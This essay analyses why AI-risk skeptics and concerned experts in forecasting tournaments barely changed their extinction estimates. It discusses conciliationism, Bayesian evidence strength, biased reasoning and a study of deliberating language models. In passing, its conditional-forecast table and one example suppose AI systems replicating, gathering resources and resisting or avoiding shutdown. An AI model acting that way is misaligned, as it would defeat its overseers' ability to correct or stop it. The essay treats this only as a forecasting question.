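Philosophers have defended a less demanding principle called conciliationism, which holds that when two equally reliable people disagree about the same evidence, each should move towards the other. In a 2007 example by David Christensen, two friends calculate an equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been right equally often before, so neither has good reason to trust their own answer over the other's.

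The collaboration's two groups stayed far apart. Their medians started at 0.1% and 25% and finished at 0.12% and 20%. Averaging the starting medians would have brought both groups to about 12.6%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds would have brought both to 1.8%.

Conciliationists think people should move toward the views of those they consider equally reliable. The philosopher Adam Elga explained why this need not lead to compromise on a subject like abortion. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither side regards the other as equally reliable on the subject. The two sides on AI risk likewise disagree about economic growth, precedent and the value of theory.

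They also had more specific grounds for distrust. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a skeptic, Blake, who complained that the concerned group "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Blake also admitted that forecasting the price of computing power was completely outside their expertise, and another skeptic, Eve, admitted something similar. A concerned participant who read those comments had some reason to discount both skeptics' forecasts.

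This defence becomes circular if the main reason for distrusting people is their answer to the disputed question. The Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives little reason to trust one side over the other. But participants could not have known that in 2022 or 2023, and the questions were not about extinction.

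Participants did expect to change their estimates if people they trusted changed theirs. Among questions closing by 2030, the one with the highest value of information for the concerned group was about alignment researchers. For the median skeptic, it was whether the XPT superforecasters would raise their median to 5%, which scored 22 times as high as the next best question. The concerned group also expected to learn from a change among superforecasters, but only about a twentieth as much as from a change among alignment researchers.

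Rosenberg and colleagues give two possible reasons for this pattern. People may defer to their own circle, or they may assume that those whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only because of important new information. The researchers think the second is more likely. Either way, if each superforecaster waits for the others to change their estimates, an argument that each finds somewhat persuasive may change hardly anyone's published number.

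### How much evidence agreement would take

Bayes' rule gives the size of the task. A person's new odds are their old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, where strength means how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. The median skeptic's starting estimate of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and the median concerned estimate of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. To move from the first to the second, a skeptic would need evidence with a strength of

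(1/3) / (1/999) = 333

A concerned participant would need equally strong evidence against the danger to adopt the skeptics' figure. Eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the danger is real, would not quite bring a skeptic to the concerned group's figure, because together they multiply the odds by 256.

The skeptics' conditional forecasts show how rarely they expected to meet evidence of that strength.

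| Change in a skeptic's estimate | From | To | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to the median during the project | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Median if evaluators find by 2030 that AI can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 0.10% | 1% | 10 |
| Median if AI causes two escalating deadly disasters by 2030 | 0.10% | 1.3% | 13 |
| Median skeptic adopts the concerned group's starting median | 0.10% | 25% | 333 |
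| Lowest skeptic adopts the concerned group's starting median | 0.0000001% | 25% | 333 million |

If two deadly disasters would have raised the median skeptic's estimate only to 1.3%, two months of conversation could hardly have raised it to 25%. An argument is also weak evidence for someone who expects clever people to make a good case whether or not AI is dangerous. Suppose a skeptic thinks there was a 90% chance of hearing such a good case if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it is not. Hearing it multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises an estimate of 0.1% to about 0.15%.

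The consistency rule limits how far a skeptic can expect to move, but it is much looser for the concerned group. Someone whose estimate is 25% could consistently think there is up to a 75% chance of later moving to 0.1%. The rule therefore helps explain why the skeptics barely changed their estimates, but not why the concerned group barely changed theirs.

### Searching for support

In the journal version of the XPT's results, Karger and colleagues propose a psychological cause. They argue that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. Someone forecasting next month's election has a reason to look for their own mistakes, while someone forecasting 2100 can collect arguments they agree with for decades without penalty. In their March 2022 plan, they had already named slow feedback as one of the main obstacles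 to good forecasts of existential risk.

Support for these explanations comes from the participants who believed most strongly in AI risk. Their forecasts were extreme for the long run but not for the short run, as one would expect if they were more careful when they expected to be scored. They also thought other people's forecasts were higher than they were, which suggests that they had not paid enough attention to those who disagreed.

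Both findings have other possible explanations. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses human abilities has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. People also commonly assume that others think as they do, even on subjects where they have not sought support for their views. And evidence about the most worried participants cannot explain why the superforecasters barely changed their estimates.

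A better test would be whether months of debate narrowed disagreements about the near future more than disagreements about 2100. The XPT data can't be used for this because too few people gave early forecasts on the short-run questions. Experts and superforecasters still differed on the AI questions that have since resolved, so the prospect of being scored did not remove disagreement.

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former researcher on biases in intelligence analysis, traces confirmation bias to several partly rational habits, such as giving less weight to evidence that conflicts with everything else one knows. These habits operate at several stages of thinking, so their effects compound.

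Suppose two readers with opposite preferences see the same ten independent arguments. Five should each double the odds and five should each halve them, so together they should change nothing. If each reader gives welcome arguments their full factor of 2 but counts unwelcome ones as only 1.5, one reader's odds rise by a factor of (2 / 1.5)⁵, or about 4.2, and the other's fall by the same factor. Their odds have then moved apart by a factor of almost 18.

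The groups' medians moved slightly closer together in both the XPT and the collaboration, whereas a bias this strong would have driven them apart. In the collaboration, the ratio of the two groups' odds fell from 333 to 208. Biased reading may have slowed this convergence without preventing it.

### What participants blamed

Several XPT participants blamed the format. Damien Laird had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted that he had ever done so in a thread of written comments, with long gaps between replies. He kept wanting to set up calls to explore people's assumptions. He accepted that calls would have been hard to organise and harder for researchers to analyse, but his biggest open question after the tournament was how much they would have improved the results.

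In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, others described losing motivation. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, but teammates usually took more than a week to give feedback. By then the commenter had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Other people's notes were often hasty and hard to follow. The commenter never felt connected to the team and thought groups of three to five would have been more engaging.

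Another participant pointed out that superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when nobody had to post on the forum. This person thought declining effort was a real but lesser cause. They suspected that experts tended to overrate the danger and superforecasters to underrate it, and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Peter McCluskey thought that the discussions achieved little after the first couple of weeks, and that the organisers had spread people's attention over too many questions (59).

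These recollections come from a few people who chose to comment, and they show that the XPT was a poor test of what good discussion can do. The 2023 collaboration was a better test because it had moderated calls on a single subject and its participants could mostly summarise the other side's case, but the medians still barely moved. Slow threads, divided attention and ignorance of the opposing case are therefore unlikely to be the main causes.

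In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger goes further and rejects lack of engagement as an explanation. Participants reached little agreement in 50 to 100 hours, and he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced much more, though nobody has tried that. The concerned group worked fewer hours than the skeptics but moved slightly further. The odds implied by its median forecast fell by a quarter, although news about regulation contributed to the fall, while the odds implied by the skeptics' median rose by a fifth.

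Karger also rejects the idea that the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, because the cruxes that would be resolved by 2030 explained little of their disagreement. He thinks the evidence points instead to different expectations about the more distant future and differences in outlook that extend beyond AI.

The collaboration could not rule out team loyalty as a reason the estimates barely changed, because FRI had recruited people for their opposing views and put them into two groups. In the final survey, Blake wrote of a "risk-concerned team" and a "risk-skeptic team". Participants might have felt that changing their minds would let their side down. A future study could test this by mixing the two sides in small groups, without labels, and asking each group for a joint forecast.

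### The same argument with different force

The collaboration's groups disagreed about how much long theoretical arguments should count, even though they understood the arguments equally well. Stella, a concerned participant, fairly described the skeptics' view that such arguments rely on vague concepts like "intelligence" and have often turned out to be wrong.

This difference alone could produce the whole gap. Two people might both start at 0.1% and hear the same five independent arguments for concern. One thinks each argument is 3.2 times as likely to survive scrutiny if the danger is real as if it is not, so that person's odds rise by a factor of 3.2⁵, or about 336, which takes them to 25%. The other thinks long arguments survive scrutiny just as often when their conclusions are false, and stays at 0.1%. More discussion of the five arguments would not close the gap, because they disagree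 about how reliable such arguments are in general.

The same problem can arise with evidence from the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system defying powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless incident that only technically counts. Their answers about how much a "yes" would change their estimates would then refer to different events.

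The collaboration did not rule out this explanation, and the skeptics' greater interest in demonstrations fits it well. But it is incomplete because it doesn't account for why one person trusts long arguments and another doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that the cause may be an outlook people find hard to put into words, or something other than reasoning.

### When discussion does help

Discussion has helped more on questions that are resolved soon. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* lists teamwork, selection and training among the reasons for the Good Judgment Project's success. Later studies found that small groups could predict better than individuals or crowds. Others found that structured discussion made experts' probabilities match real frequencies more closely, even when everyone had read the same background material.

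Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether language models benefit in the same way. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus contest. The questions had opened after the models' training data ended, and their outcomes were already known when the test was run. Three models forecast each question separately. Each then read all three forecasts, with the reasons for them, and gave a revised forecast. The researchers scored the group's median forecast before and after this exchange.

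Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others used three copies of one model. In half of the conditions, every model received the same background information, and in the other half each received a different part of it. The table gives the average logarithmic penalty (lower is better).

| Group | Before | After | Chance of a difference this large if discussion had no effect |
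|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 1.7% |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 18% |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 14% |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 72% |

The 4% improvement in the first row means that the typical probability given to what actually happened rose from 60.6% to 61.8%. Even this result is tentative, because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests and didn't adjust for that. The simplest adjustment raises the p-value from 1.7% to about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

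Background information made no measurable difference to the models' accuracy, so they did not improve by pooling facts. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of one model make the same errors and therefore gain no new perspective from reading one another's answers. The same may be true of people, so a team of like-minded specialists could discuss AI risk for months and come to agree more closely without becoming more accurate.

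By that standard, it was sensible to bring skeptics and concerned specialists together, but none of this research gave FRI reason to expect them to agree about 2100. The studies measured whether forecasts became more accurate, which can happen without consensus. The gain among language models was also tiny compared with a 333-fold gap in odds. Human teams in a forecasting contest can learn whose arguments to trust because they see questions resolve, but participants in the XPT and the collaboration couldn't do this for questions about extinction.

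### A failure of reasoning or a response to weak evidence

The argument that this was a failure of reasoning starts with the size of the remaining gap. If the available evidence supports roughly one probability, 0.12% and 20% cannot both be close to it, so at least one group of able people made a large error that two months of criticism did not correct. Even the most worried skeptic ended with a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group.

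A very low estimate also requires great confidence that the other side is wrong. Someone who sees a 1% chance that the concerned group's median of 20% is right must put the risk at 0.2% or more. A skeptic at that group's final median of 0.12% can therefore give the 20% figure at most a 0.6% chance of being right. Someone whose estimate is one in a billion can give it at most a one in 200 million chance, which is very hard to defend when the concerned group includes people with strong forecasting records.

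Skeptics can answer that they cannot give so much credence to every alarming theory. Suppose there are a hundred independent theories, each of which, if correct, implies a 25% chance of some disaster this century. Someone who gave each theory a 10% chance of being correct would have to conclude that there was a 92% chance of at least one disaster. People therefore have to dismiss most such theories with high confidence, although few have as much support from specialists as the case for AI risk does.

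The other defence is that the participants learned little new. The skeptics had already spent four months in the XPT, and the concerned group had thought about the subject for longer. People should not change their estimates just because someone repeats an argument they have already taken into account. If the participants had converged out of politeness or fatigue, they would have looked more reasonable, but their estimates would not have been more accurate.

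The direction in which people changed their estimates can help show whether they were slow to learn or reasonably held steady. In both FRI projects, the more worried group lowered its median. If worried people expect another debate to lower their estimates, consistency requires them to lower those estimates now. A similar argument applies to superforecasters, who have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and, in the LEAP panel, have been raising their forecasts of its impact. Both patterns are short, and dropouts and news may explain much of the worried group's decline.

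Most participants heard familiar arguments and saw little new evidence, so staying close to their starting estimates was defensible. The extreme confidence of the lowest estimates is harder to justify. The participants' conditional forecasts are a fairer test of their willingness to update than two months of debate, because they said in advance what would change their estimates. Anyone who said the answer to the replication question would do so will fail that test if they ignore the answer in 2030.
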